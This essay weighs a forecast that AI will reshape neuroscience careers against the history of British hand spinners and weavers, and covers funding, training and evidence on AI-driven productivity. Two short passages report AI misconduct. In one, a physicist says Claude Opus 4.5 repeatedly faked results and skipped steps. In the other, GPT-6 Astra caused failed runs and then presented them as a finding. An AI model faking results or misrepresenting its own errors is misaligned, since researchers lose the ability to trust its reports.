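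These jobs are much harder for a robot than moving vials. Vials all have the same shape and stay where the robot puts them, but a mouse wriggles, and the blood vessels are in slightly different places in each brain. Mistakes are also more serious. The Liverpool robot could ruin a mixture and move on to the next within minutes, but a robot that botches an operation harms an animal and may waste weeks of training. It can't learn by failing thousands of times, as an AI model can with proofs, and regulators would be right to stop anyone who let it try. Albergotti himself expects automated animal studies to be controversial.

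Harris's timing therefore seems reasonable for surgery and probe insertion. For other experimental tasks, his end point of a robot that is better than a skilled technician may be too strict. A laboratory only needs one that is reliable and cheap enough to work through the night. It could also redesign experiments to require less handling, for example by letting a mouse walk from its cage into the apparatus whenever it wants to work for water. Changes like these could reduce the demand for experimental labour well before any robot can perform surgery on a mouse.

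## The comparison with textile workers

In The Transmitter, Harris uses the history of British cloth to guess who will gain while experiments still need human hands, and what will happen to them afterwards. By his account, machines took over spinning decades before weaving. Hand spinners lost out, but hand-loom weavers had a "golden age" of cheap yarn and high demand until the power loom ended it. He thinks pure mathematicians may soon lose out as the spinners did, while biologists and other experimental scientists might have a boom like the weavers'.

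Harris has the order of events right. But weavers' pay collapsed while power looms were still rare, and the new occupations he mentions came too late for most of the people who needed them. The history is therefore gloomier for biologists than he suggests.

### The hand spinners

Spinners twist raw fibre into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 around 1795. Harris dates the industrialisation of spinning to the 1760s, roughly when the steep fall in hours began.

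Humphries and Schneider estimate in *Stranded spinsters* (2018) that by 1750 Britain may have needed more than 500,000 full-time hand spinners for its cotton, wool and flax. No other manufacturing job employed so many people. Most spinners were women and children who worked at home, in all parts of the country. Factory spinners in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners typically had, but there were far fewer factory jobs, and most were near rivers in a few districts, too far away for a mother who spun in East Anglia. By the early 1800s hundreds of thousands of people had lost this work, and many of their families relied on parish relief.

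Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779, more than 30 years before the Luddites, but soon gave up. The historians John and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought they stopped because the growing trade quickly re-employed anyone who lost a job. Some former spinners did take up weaving, but Humphries and Schneider say the extra work went to male weavers in the new textile districts of the north, so it did not help spinners' families in Suffolk.

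Economic historians still argue about why machine spinning started in Britain. Robert Allen believes that hand spinners' rising earnings made the machines worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, dispute this, and Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that their data are of little use for understanding the incentives to mechanise. If Allen is right, machines came first to work that had become expensive, whereas AI probably reached pure mathematics early because a computer can check a proof. The order in which machines took over the textile trades would then be a poor guide to which science AI will take over next.

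### Why cheap yarn helped the weavers

Suppose a piece of cloth costs 100 pence, half of it for yarn and half for the weaver. If machines make yarn 80 per cent cheaper, the yarn costs 10 pence and the cloth 60, which is 40 per cent less than before.

How much more cloth people buy depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by a factor of (100/60)², or about 2.8. With an elasticity of 0.5, they rise by a factor of √(100/60), or about 1.3. Because sales rise in both cases and no machine can weave yet, human weavers have more work.

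Weavers can also earn more for each piece, at least until new weavers arrive. If the existing weavers can't make more cloth than before, buyers will still pay 100 pence a piece, and up to 90 pence of that can go to the weaver. The table shows what happens with an elasticity of 2 as people join the trade and make more cloth.

| Situation | Cloth made | Price per piece | Cost of yarn | Left for the weaver |
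|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine spinning | 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cheap yarn, no extra cloth | 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Cheap yarn, twice as much cloth | 2 | 71 | 10 | 61 |
| Cheap yarn, 2.8 times as much | 2.8 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Cheap yarn, four times as much | 4 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

In the last row, weavers earn less per piece than they did at the start, even though there is still no power loom. This happens much sooner if demand is less elastic. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the amount of cloth cuts the price of a piece to 25 pence, of which the weaver keeps 15.

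Acemoglu and Johnson put the real boom at about 1780 to 1800, when weavers are supposed to have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. They cite Duncan Bythell, a historian of the weavers, who describes a trade that people could learn easily, carry on at home and start with very little money. Many people therefore took it up, and the number of hand-loom cotton weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806.

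### How weavers' pay fell before power looms took over

The figures below come from statistics that George Wood compiled in 1910 and Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce. Twelve old pence made a shilling and 240 made a pound.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Their weekly pay | Factory weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | Few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 75 pence | 56,000 |

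Hand-loom weavers' pay had more than halved by 1820, when they still outnumbered factory weavers by more than 20 to one. The rate for weaving muslin in Bolton had started to drop around 1800. Near Colne, another Lancashire town, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but less than 27 in 1816. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. The best power looms of the mid-1820s could each do the work of seven or eight hand looms. Even if all 14,150 had been that fast, power looms would have made less than a third of the cloth in 1820.

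Some of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described much the same thing. Acemoglu and Johnson mostly blame the power loom, and they are surely right about the years after 1820. The earlier fall looks more like the bottom row of the first table, with too many weavers making too much cloth, though war and bad years for trade must have contributed.

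Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so when the rate fell, a weaver had to produce more to earn the same, and the extra cloth pushed the rate down further. By the 1830s, people thought weavers were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. The same could happen to scientists, who compete partly on the number of papers they publish. If agents make papers easy to produce, each one will count for less, and a researcher who wants to keep up will have to produce more.

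So a boom in experimental biology could end in overcrowding well before a robot can operate on a mouse. Whether it does depends largely on how long the boom lasts, which Harris leaves open. Neuroscientists need years of training, and universities limit the places. A 30-year boom would leave plenty of time to train too many, but in 30 months hardly anyone new could qualify, so most of the gains would go to people who already had the skills, as in the second row of the table.

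Few weavers left the trade when their pay collapsed. There was little other work in Lancashire, and many disliked the idea of factory work. A weaver at home decided when to work, and the historian E.P. Thompson wrote that entering a mill meant falling from "a self-motivated man, however poor" to a servant. Scientists also put up with a lot for independence. The Transmitter's *‘High risk, high reward’* (2026) reports a survey of more than 300 early-career neuroscientists in which students at every level still wanted academic careers, despite two years of funding cuts. People may likewise keep trying to enter research long after its prospects have declined.

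### How long the new occupations took to arrive

Harris ends his history hopefully, with new careers for civil engineers, railway workers and office workers. Acemoglu and Johnson agree that such work eventually made a great difference. But they find that new kinds of work became central to industrialisation no earlier than the railways of the 1830s, and became widespread only after about 1850, when a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64.

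Other industries did not make up for the loss in the meantime either. By Allen's price index, which Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, average real wages across the economy hardly rose until the 1820s or 1830s. Workers in general did better by a rival index, but weavers' pay collapsed by both.

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machines did not reduce the need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that his opinion had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poverty at the time.

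Acemoglu and Johnson also disagree with Harris about how much of this was inevitable. He writes that the machine breakers could not hold back the economic changes. They argue, in effect, that factory owners chose long hours and harsh discipline at a time when workers had no legal right to bargain together and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Conditions improved later partly because workers gained votes and unions. If they are right, what happens to scientists will depend on decisions as well as technology. For example, a university that saves money on data analysis could hire more people to run experiments or employ fewer people.

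Ownership of the machines also mattered. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to Parliament that small spinning jennies were in the hands of the poor, while the big patented machines mostly belonged to the rich. A neuroscientist who relies on Claude Code or Codex pays to use a tool owned by one of a few companies, and that company can raise the price or withdraw access.

The best precedent for optimism is the much later rise in weavers' productivity. According to Bessen's *More/Better Machines*, an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802. The weaver of 1902 ran seven or eight power looms at once, so each loom made only about three times as much as the old hand loom. Bessen credits much of the saving in labour to knowledge and skills that weavers acquired, separately from any invention. A scientist who learns to supervise eight AI agents well might be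 in a similar position. But by 1862 Britain had only about 3,000 hand-loom cotton weavers left, so most of those who lost their trade never saw these gains.

### Who the spinners are in science

Harris compares pure mathematicians to the spinners, but the comparison fits quantitative neuroscientists like him better. The weavers gained from the spinners' loss because they needed yarn, whereas biologists need very few new theorems. AI could put every number theorist out of work without making experiments on mice any cheaper. Biology's closest equivalent to yarn is data analysis, together with ideas for new experiments, so its closest equivalent to the spinners is the people who analyse data for a living.

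The two trades also overlap in science, so Harris's forecast works better for tasks than for professions. In many laboratories the same doctoral student trains the mice and writes the code. If an agent takes over the coding, that student has more time for the mice, but a colleague who only writes code may have no work left.

Unlike yarn, which is useless until somebody weaves it, an analysis of open data can be useful without any new experiment. A funder could therefore respond to cheap analysis by buying more of it and paying for fewer experiments, which would be the opposite of the weavers' boom. In a blog post that he calls speculative, Mulvany worries that AI-generated findings will arrive first and take funding from work that AI can't produce so easily.

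Some evidence supports Harris. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Google DeepMind's researchers think tests have become the slow and expensive part of research. If so, experimenters are now like weavers with more yarn than they can weave, and cheaper analysis should make their work more valuable.

That would also give companies a stronger reason to automate it, because the more a laboratory pays for skilled workers, the more it will pay for a robot that can replace some of them. Acemoglu and Johnson note that the first important textile inventions of the eighteenth century were in weaving. Faster weaving used up more yarn, which encouraged people to build spinning machines, and these made weaving the slow step.

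Even a real boom could give biologists less control over their work. Experimenters might be busy and well paid while an AI agent chose most of their experiments. The results on AI's choice of experiments make this fairly plausible. Thompson complained about this loss of independence in the mills as much as about pay.

### Fixed budgets and free copies

Shoppers bought more cloth when it got cheaper. Neuroscience has few customers of that kind, because governments are the largest funders of its laboratories. *Which sources fund your neuroscience research?* (López Lloreda, 2025) reports this from a survey of people who run such laboratories. Governments usually set a science budget and then decide what to buy with it.

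Under a fixed budget, Harris's boom would still happen, but it would be smaller. Suppose a funder has £100 million and each study costs £1 million, half for analysis and half for experiments, so the funder can pay for 100 studies. If analysis becomes 80 per cent cheaper, a study costs £600,000 and the same budget pays for about 167. Spending on experiments rises from £50 million to £83 million, so experimenters still gain, but at the expense of analysts, as spending on analysis falls from £50 million to £17 million.

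The gain is smaller if experiments already made up most of the cost, as they may in work with animals. If analysis was only a fifth of the cost, the study becomes 16 per cent cheaper, and spending on experiments rises by about 19 per cent instead of 67 per cent.

Flanagan, writing for the OECD, says that almost three-quarters of research and development in its member countries is in the private sector. Harris hopes investment will surge as treatments become achievable, and drug companies seem much more likely to supply it than governments with fixed research budgets. The companies would probably spend it on diseases with paying patients, so a biologist who studies how mice make decisions might get little of the money.

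Public funding for research in the United States has recently been shrinking. Almeida (2026), in *Survey*, reports that halfway through the 2026 fiscal year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, had awarded 74 per cent fewer competitive grants than the average for the same period in 2021 to 2024. In the first example above, a budget cut of 40 per cent would wipe out the experimenters' gain. Cuts on this scale could easily hide a boom or prevent one.

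Findings also differ from cloth because one copy serves everyone. Each person needs their own shirt, but once someone has shown that neurons in a brain area respond to light, nobody has to pay for that result again, except to check it. Demand can keep growing only if people keep asking new questions. Neuroscience still has plenty of them, and the personal answers that Harris imagines would be a bit like shirts, since each would be made for one person. So this difference probably does little to weaken his forecast for biology.

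The comparison with textile workers makes Harris's forecast for mathematics harsher. Hand-loom weavers could compete with factories by accepting less money, which is how 240,000 of them were still at work in 1831. A mathematician who proves a theorem a week after an AI can't compete on price, because the credit goes to whoever proved it first. Research careers in pure mathematics could therefore collapse faster than the textile trades did. Mathematics departments may last longer, because universities also pay mathematicians to teach, and hand spinners had no second product of that kind.

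### Doctoral places and junior jobs in 2026

Humphries and Schneider warn that job losses are easy to miss when they fall on part-time workers on the edge of a trade. Many spinners who lost work dropped out of sight within their families. In science the equivalents might be research assistants and doctoral students. If a laboratory does not take a student next year, nobody loses a job, and the number of professors stays the same.

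US universities are cutting doctoral places, but the people who run the programmes mainly blame money. *Nature* surveyed about 80 biology programmes, and 40 of the 45 that replied had cut their PhD classes or planned to, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *PhD programs shrink amid federal spending cuts*. The programmes that didn't reply may have cut less. The Transmitter's *Early-Career Researcher Resource Center* reports that some leading neuroscience departments planned to shrink their classes by 25 to 40 per cent. In physics, a third of departments planned to admit fewer first-year students for autumn 2025, while about half expected no change. Departments making cuts most often cited lost or uncertain federal funding, according to APS News (2026).

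The students who do get in face the same shortage. The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) describes a survey of 50 programme directors, whose major concerns included finding laboratories for new students and the students' later career prospects. Almeida also cites a March survey of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers by the health news site STAT. More than a quarter had laid off staff, over 40 per cent had cancelled planned projects, and two-thirds were advising their students to look for careers outside academia.

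There was no sign of a weavers' boom for American biologists in 2026, and no good evidence that AI was taking their jobs. But lost funding and AI may not remain separate causes of job losses for long. A professor who can no longer afford a student may try an AI agent, find that it does the analysis well enough, and never replace the student, even when the money returns.

Figures for graduates in general are a little more reassuring. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026) describes a report on 710 people early in their careers and 30 employers. It found that fear of AI had changed many students' plans, while employers described less drastic changes. However, the sample of employers was small, and the report was not about research jobs.

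### Who learns to check the machines

Thompson describes how a weaver's children learned the trade. The youngest wound bobbins, older ones looked for faults in the cloth, and adolescents worked a second or third loom. Doctoral students also start with simple jobs, such as cleaning data and fixing code, and these are the jobs that agents do best.

Scientists still need to be trained, at least for now, whereas it mattered little whether anyone learned hand weaving once it was dying out. Harris expects people to go on choosing questions, refining concepts and checking conclusions, and someone who has never analysed any data will probably do these badly. LaBRI's *The Industrialization of Research*, another essay that compares AI science to industrialisation, puts the training of the next generation first among its seven questions.

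Nicolas Schuck, who runs a cognitive neuroscience laboratory at the University of Hamburg, describes facing this problem in The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*. In March 2026 he was one of about 30 laboratory heads who watched a demonstration of Claude Code in Barbados. Three weeks later, at his laboratory's retreat, he and a few others built a prototype of a complex analysis within a day. This shocked the others in the group, and for the rest of the retreat people talked about AI instead of their projects over lunch and dinner.

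His doctoral students worried most about losing the time to develop deep skills. They have limited funding and compete with others who may use AI to publish one result after another. They wondered whether funders would still pay for training or would see a student who works without AI as too expensive. Some were unsure how much of an agent's output they needed to understand. But many people in the laboratory were amazed at how well AI handled some of the tedious work.

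The first principle of *Lab Policy on the Use of Generative and Agentic AI* (Schuck, 2026) is "Don't outsource your scientific training and development." Under the policy, lab members should normally develop research questions, interpret results and write arguments themselves, but they can hand over reformatting, routine code and polishing of their prose to AI. Everyone should know basic programming, because people often do their thinking while they build a model. If a student can't tell whether a task is one they can hand over, Schuck takes this as a reason to do it without AI.

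The policy also asks people to test AI output with a separate script where they can, instead of asking the AI whether it was right. A script that checks whether every reference exists is more reliable than a chatbot's opinion of the list. Schuck wrote the policy with help from Claude Opus 4.7, though he says all the ideas came from people.

Some evidence supports the students' fear. Schuck cites an Anthropic study in which software developers who used AI while learning to code did worse in later tests of learning and comprehension. In The Transmitter's *Rethinking neuroscience graduate education in the age of AI* (2026), Mark Goldman of the University of California, Davis, compares AI to navigation apps, which made it easy to get around but have reportedly weakened people's spatial memory. Neither example is about neuroscientists, and a student who uses AI as a tutor might learn more than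 one who struggles alone.

Schuck's rules can't remove the pressure that worries his students most. If they build models by hand and students elsewhere don't, they may finish with better skills but fewer papers, and hiring committees find papers much easier to count than skills. Schuck wants neuroscientists to agree on norms for the whole field, as mathematicians tried to do with the Leiden Declaration. He also has to judge how far to trust each result, because like most laboratory heads he spends far less time with the data and code than his students do. He finds this harder now that an agent may have produced the result.

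Broader training might help with that. In The Transmitter's *How will neuroscience training need to change in the future?*, Michael Stryker of the University of California, San Francisco, argues that programmes should make students competent in all the major areas of neuroscience in their first few years, and that this need not make a PhD longer. Someone who knows several areas is more likely to notice when an agent's answer contradicts what researchers in another area already know.

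Diane Lipscombe argues in The Transmitter's *The changing nature of the neuroscience Ph.D* (2026) that the best science cannot continue without early-stage scientists and their new ideas. A funder that measures only results per dollar may still prefer an AI agent to a student, because the benefit of training comes years later and often goes to a different laboratory. Grants would have to pay for training itself, even if an agent could have done the student's first few analyses within hours.

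## What the public gains, and how soon

Harris is more confident about AI's benefits for people who use science than for scientists. In The Transmitter, he compares the users to buyers of factory cloth, almost all of whom could afford better clothes than before. AI has made some research tasks faster, and it has probably increased the number of papers, since monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled in two years. But patients gain only if the faster work or extra papers produce usable knowledge, and there is much less evidence of that.

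### Scientists' accounts of faster work

*The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) reports that Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, finished a research paper in two weeks with Claude Opus 4.5. Schwartz estimates that it would otherwise have taken three to five months, or roughly six to 11 times as long.

Schwartz guided the model as he would a second-year graduate student. It repeatedly faked results and skipped steps. He spent more than 50 hours overseeing it, reviewed 110 drafts, and checked its answers against his own calculations, which he kept from the model. Someone with less expertise might well have finished sooner but produced a paper that was wrong.

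Other researchers at Harvard report similar gains. Some have used AI to scan the fine structure of brains seven times faster, which is notable because it speeds up measurement rather than analysis. But these accounts all come from the people involved, and nobody seems to have run the same projects without AI for comparison. Panels and journalists also tend to hear less about projects where AI wasted time. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial from 2025 in which coding agents made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, alongside other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 per cent. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but it is still a good reason to compare projects with and without AI.

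### Why a faster step may not speed up the whole

Suppose data analysis takes 40 per cent of the time in a project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The other work still takes 60 per cent of the original time and the analysis now takes 4 per cent, so the project takes 64 per cent of its former time. That is a 1.6-fold gain. In general, if a step takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster:

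new time = (1 − p) + p/s

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the analysis became 100 times faster instead of ten, the project would still take 60.4 per cent of its former time, and even instant analysis couldn't cut that below 60 per cent. Schwartz gained much more because a paper in theoretical physics is nearly all calculation and writing.

A new medical treatment is closer to the opposite extreme, since most of the time is spent on testing in animals and patients. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and real treatments vary widely.

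| Situation | Analysis and design | Laboratory and animal work | Clinical trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 years | 3 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| Analysis ten times faster | 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 10.2 |
| Instant analysis | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Analysis ten times faster, laboratory work twice as fast | 0.2 | 1.5 | 7 | 8.7 |

The tenfold improvement in analysis brings the treatment to patients 1.2 times as fast. Trials are slow partly because researchers have to recruit volunteers and wait to see what happens to them. If they need to know whether a drug still works after two years, they have to wait two years.

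The neuroscientist and journalist Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, complains that companies, funders and policymakers treat AI as something to sprinkle on science to speed it up. He borrows an analogy in which a tollbooth delays traffic and the authorities respond by adding lanes.

AI could help patients more by improving the candidates that enter trials. Suppose one candidate in ten works. If AI raised that to one in five by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would yield twice as many treatments, although each would take as long as before. That would be worth more than any of the time savings in the table. Google DeepMind's liver fibrosis test, in which the agent picked better drugs than the scientist, gives some reason for hope. But the test covered only five drugs and used cells, so it provides very little evidence about success rates in people.

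### Treatments for rare diseases

For the rare diseases in Harris's example, cheap analysis should help most at the beginning, when nobody has looked for the cause or checked whether an existing drug might work. Existing drugs are especially attractive because researchers already know a lot about their safety.

The later costs are harder to avoid. Suppose a treatment for a disease that affects 500 people costs £60 million to develop, including £10 million for analysis. If AI made the analysis free, the cost per patient would fall from £120,000 to £100,000. That would be enough to secure funding if funders will pay £110,000 per patient, but not if they will pay only £50,000. Harris is therefore probably right about some rare diseases, mainly those that already came close to attracting investment.

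Trials for rare diseases are also difficult because there are so few patients, a problem money can't fix. Suppose 30 per cent of patients improve without a treatment and 50 per cent improve with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial needs about 93 people in each group, or 186 in all. If doctors know of only 400 people with the disease, nearly half of them would have to take part. A trial of a treatment with a much larger effect would need far fewer people. AI might find more patients by searching medical records, or help researchers use past patients as part of the comparison group, but it can't increase the number of people who have the disease.

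AlphaFold offers a test of whether AI helps with neglected problems. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to its predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second, so AlphaFold shifted attention towards proteins that scientists had studied less. But Hill and Stein found no sign that early-stage drug development had followed.

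One of the most celebrated AI tools in biology has measurably increased knowledge of these proteins, but so far there has been no measurable progress towards treatments that target them. That progress might still come, since drug developers usually build on basic research that takes years to accumulate. Researchers have kept determining structures in the laboratory at almost the same rate, and appear to have used the tool's predictions to help.

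### More code, but no more use

Harris also expects technology users to benefit, and software is the field where AI has advanced the most. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include fewer undetected AI users. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

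| What they measured | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases, the finished versions that people can install, rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think the remaining human work held the developers back, because people still had to review changes and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, output at one stage is:

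output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from 1 unit of each, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code gives the same increase to the nearest whole number.

The researchers also found that new apps became more common in three of four large online stores and stayed about as common in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Many of them may have been poor, or users may not have found the good ones yet, but the data can't show which.

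This is discouraging for Harris because software should be an easy case. An app needs no clinical trial, and a user can often tell within minutes whether it's good. But Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields, and they couldn't observe software that companies build for their own use. Total use is also a crude measure of benefit. A research paper that leads to a cure is worth more than a thousand unread ones, but it too might have few readers in its first three months.

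### What AI has done to the range of research

The largest study of AI's effects on science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, including the sociologist James Evans of the University of Chicago. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI as a research method. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

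Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Their teams were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists (1.99 on average, compared with 2.89 in other teams).

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They took random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers, which covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than those that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers call these groups "lonely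 crowds", because many people work on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

Most of the papers behind these findings used older methods of machine learning, so the findings are weak evidence about agents. Hao and colleagues found that the career advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. An ambitious scientist in a rich laboratory is more likely to adopt AI and would probably have published more anyway. The evidence of narrowing comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't prove that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. Papers that share a method will also share some vocabulary, which may explain part of the difference.

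The pattern is still plausible because the availability of data explains it best. Hao and colleagues found that the use of AI had little connection to how important or well funded a topic was, but a strong one to how much data it had. AlphaFold had the opposite effect, drawing researchers towards neglected proteins, perhaps because it supplied information where there had been none. Harris's agents would mostly reuse existing recordings, so they seem more likely to concentrate research on brain areas and tasks that laboratories have already recorded well, such as mice turning wheels. The public might then get few answers about conditions that nobody has measured.

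In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell suggests how language models could make this worse. Scientists who need jobs copy the kinds of paper that journals accept, and these become genres with standard methods and ways of arguing. Language models are very good at reproducing genres. Farrell describes how another political scientist, Andy Hall, suggested that one academic could use Claude Code to write thousands of empirical papers a year, then used it to replicate one of his own papers.

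Farrell also sees a benefit in that experiment. Replication is important and tedious, and it brings scientists little prestige, so they do too little of it. The public could gain from it quite soon, because a reliable reanalysis showing that a common treatment doesn't work could help patients without their having to wait for a new drug. But journals and funders would have to reward such work, because scientists looking for jobs currently have better reasons to publish something new.

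### Whether academic science can keep up

Leaders of AI companies expect far larger gains than any of these studies found. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) lists several of their forecasts, including Dario Amodei's estimate that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into five to ten. The group is "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of these claims but agrees with their direction.

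Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold acceleration. By Amdahl's law, a single project can go ten times faster only if AI speeds up steps that took at least 90 per cent of its time. In the hypothetical treatment above, trials and approval take 58 per cent. Medicine as a whole could still advance faster than any one project if many more projects ran in parallel, but that would require more laboratories, money and volunteers.

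Most scientists have also been slow to use the newest models. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) read the sentences around more than a million citations to distinguish papers that used large, general-purpose foundation models from papers that only mentioned them. The share of publications that used or customised such a model rose from 0.06 per cent in 2016 to 1.5 per cent in 2024. For comparison, they cite an estimate that 36 per cent of biomedical studies use microscopy.

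The models scientists used were typically at least three years old when the papers came out, and in physics they averaged six. In 2024 the average model that developers built was 6.9 times larger, by number of adjustable values, than the average one that scientists adopted. Papers that used larger models appeared in somewhat higher-impact journals and collected more citations, which Trišović and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that scientists are missing out by using smaller ones. This evidence is weak because laboratories that can afford large models have other advantages. A small model may also be the right choice for jobs such as counting cells in images.

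With the same delay, scientists would begin using the agents of 2026 routinely in about 2029 to 2032. The delay will probably be shorter, because anyone can instruct an agent in plain English, and the recent surge of papers on arXiv suggests that many people already do. The 1.5 per cent figure also leaves out most everyday use of chatbots for writing and coding, because scientists rarely cite a model for that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by November 2026, biologists acknowledged using language models almost as often as specialised tools like AlphaFold.

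### Thirty years, months or weeks

Harris ends his essay by saying it "could be 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks" before machines take over biologists' work. He is not estimating when patients will benefit. Counting from July 2026, those periods end in 2056, January 2029 and early 2027.

Harris attaches no probabilities to the three options, and as a forecast they are almost impossible to get wrong. They work better as a warning against planning for only one of them. A student starting a five-year doctorate would graduate into a transformed profession in two of the three cases, and in the third could have most of a career before the change.

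The shortest option, thirty weeks, is hard to reconcile with the rest of Harris's essay. He thinks robots are many years from matching people at physical experiments, and machines can't take over all of a biologist's work until they can do those too. Agents could take over much of the analysis in thirty weeks, but that isn't a believable estimate for surgery on mice.

Harris adds that the timing is as hard to predict now as it would have been in 1790. An observer then, choosing from the same list, should have picked 30 years, the longest option. Even that would have been too short for machines to replace hand-loom weavers, who still far outnumbered factory weavers in 1820. But no spinning or weaving machine ever improved as quickly as AI is improving now.

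### What falling costs and rising scores can predict

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a 725-fold drop. Across the five tests, the cost fell about 47 per cent per quarter, or 13-fold a year.

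*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the fall ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye also find that the fall slows, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given level to 4.7-fold two years later.

If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, they would fall about fourfold in 30 weeks and 600-fold in 30 months. In 30 years they would fall by an absurd factor with 34 digits, so the trend must end well before 2056, Harris's longest date. It is useful only for estimating prices over the next year or two.

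Even over 30 months, the fall in AI prices may matter less than it sounds. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each agent's run, and a 13-fold drop would bring that to 13 cents. Few laboratories would change their plans to save $1.55 a run. One reader commented beneath Roodman and Bye's article that open-ended work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, so the total cost would fall much more slowly than the price of AI. For Schwartz's paper, for example, his oversight alone cost more than $5,000 if his time was worth $100 an hour, and a cheaper model wouldn't have reduced that. Another reader asked how much of the fall in prices came from AI companies selling at a loss.

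Capability has also risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues say was above the earlier trend. The index ranks models well, but it doesn't measure how much of any job they can do, so nobody knows what score a model would need to run a neuroscience laboratory.

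Epoch AI tried to measure that more directly by testing models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but that their work on every task would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which prevented 22 per cent of runs from returning an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Stronger models, including Fable 5.2, followed within weeks, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

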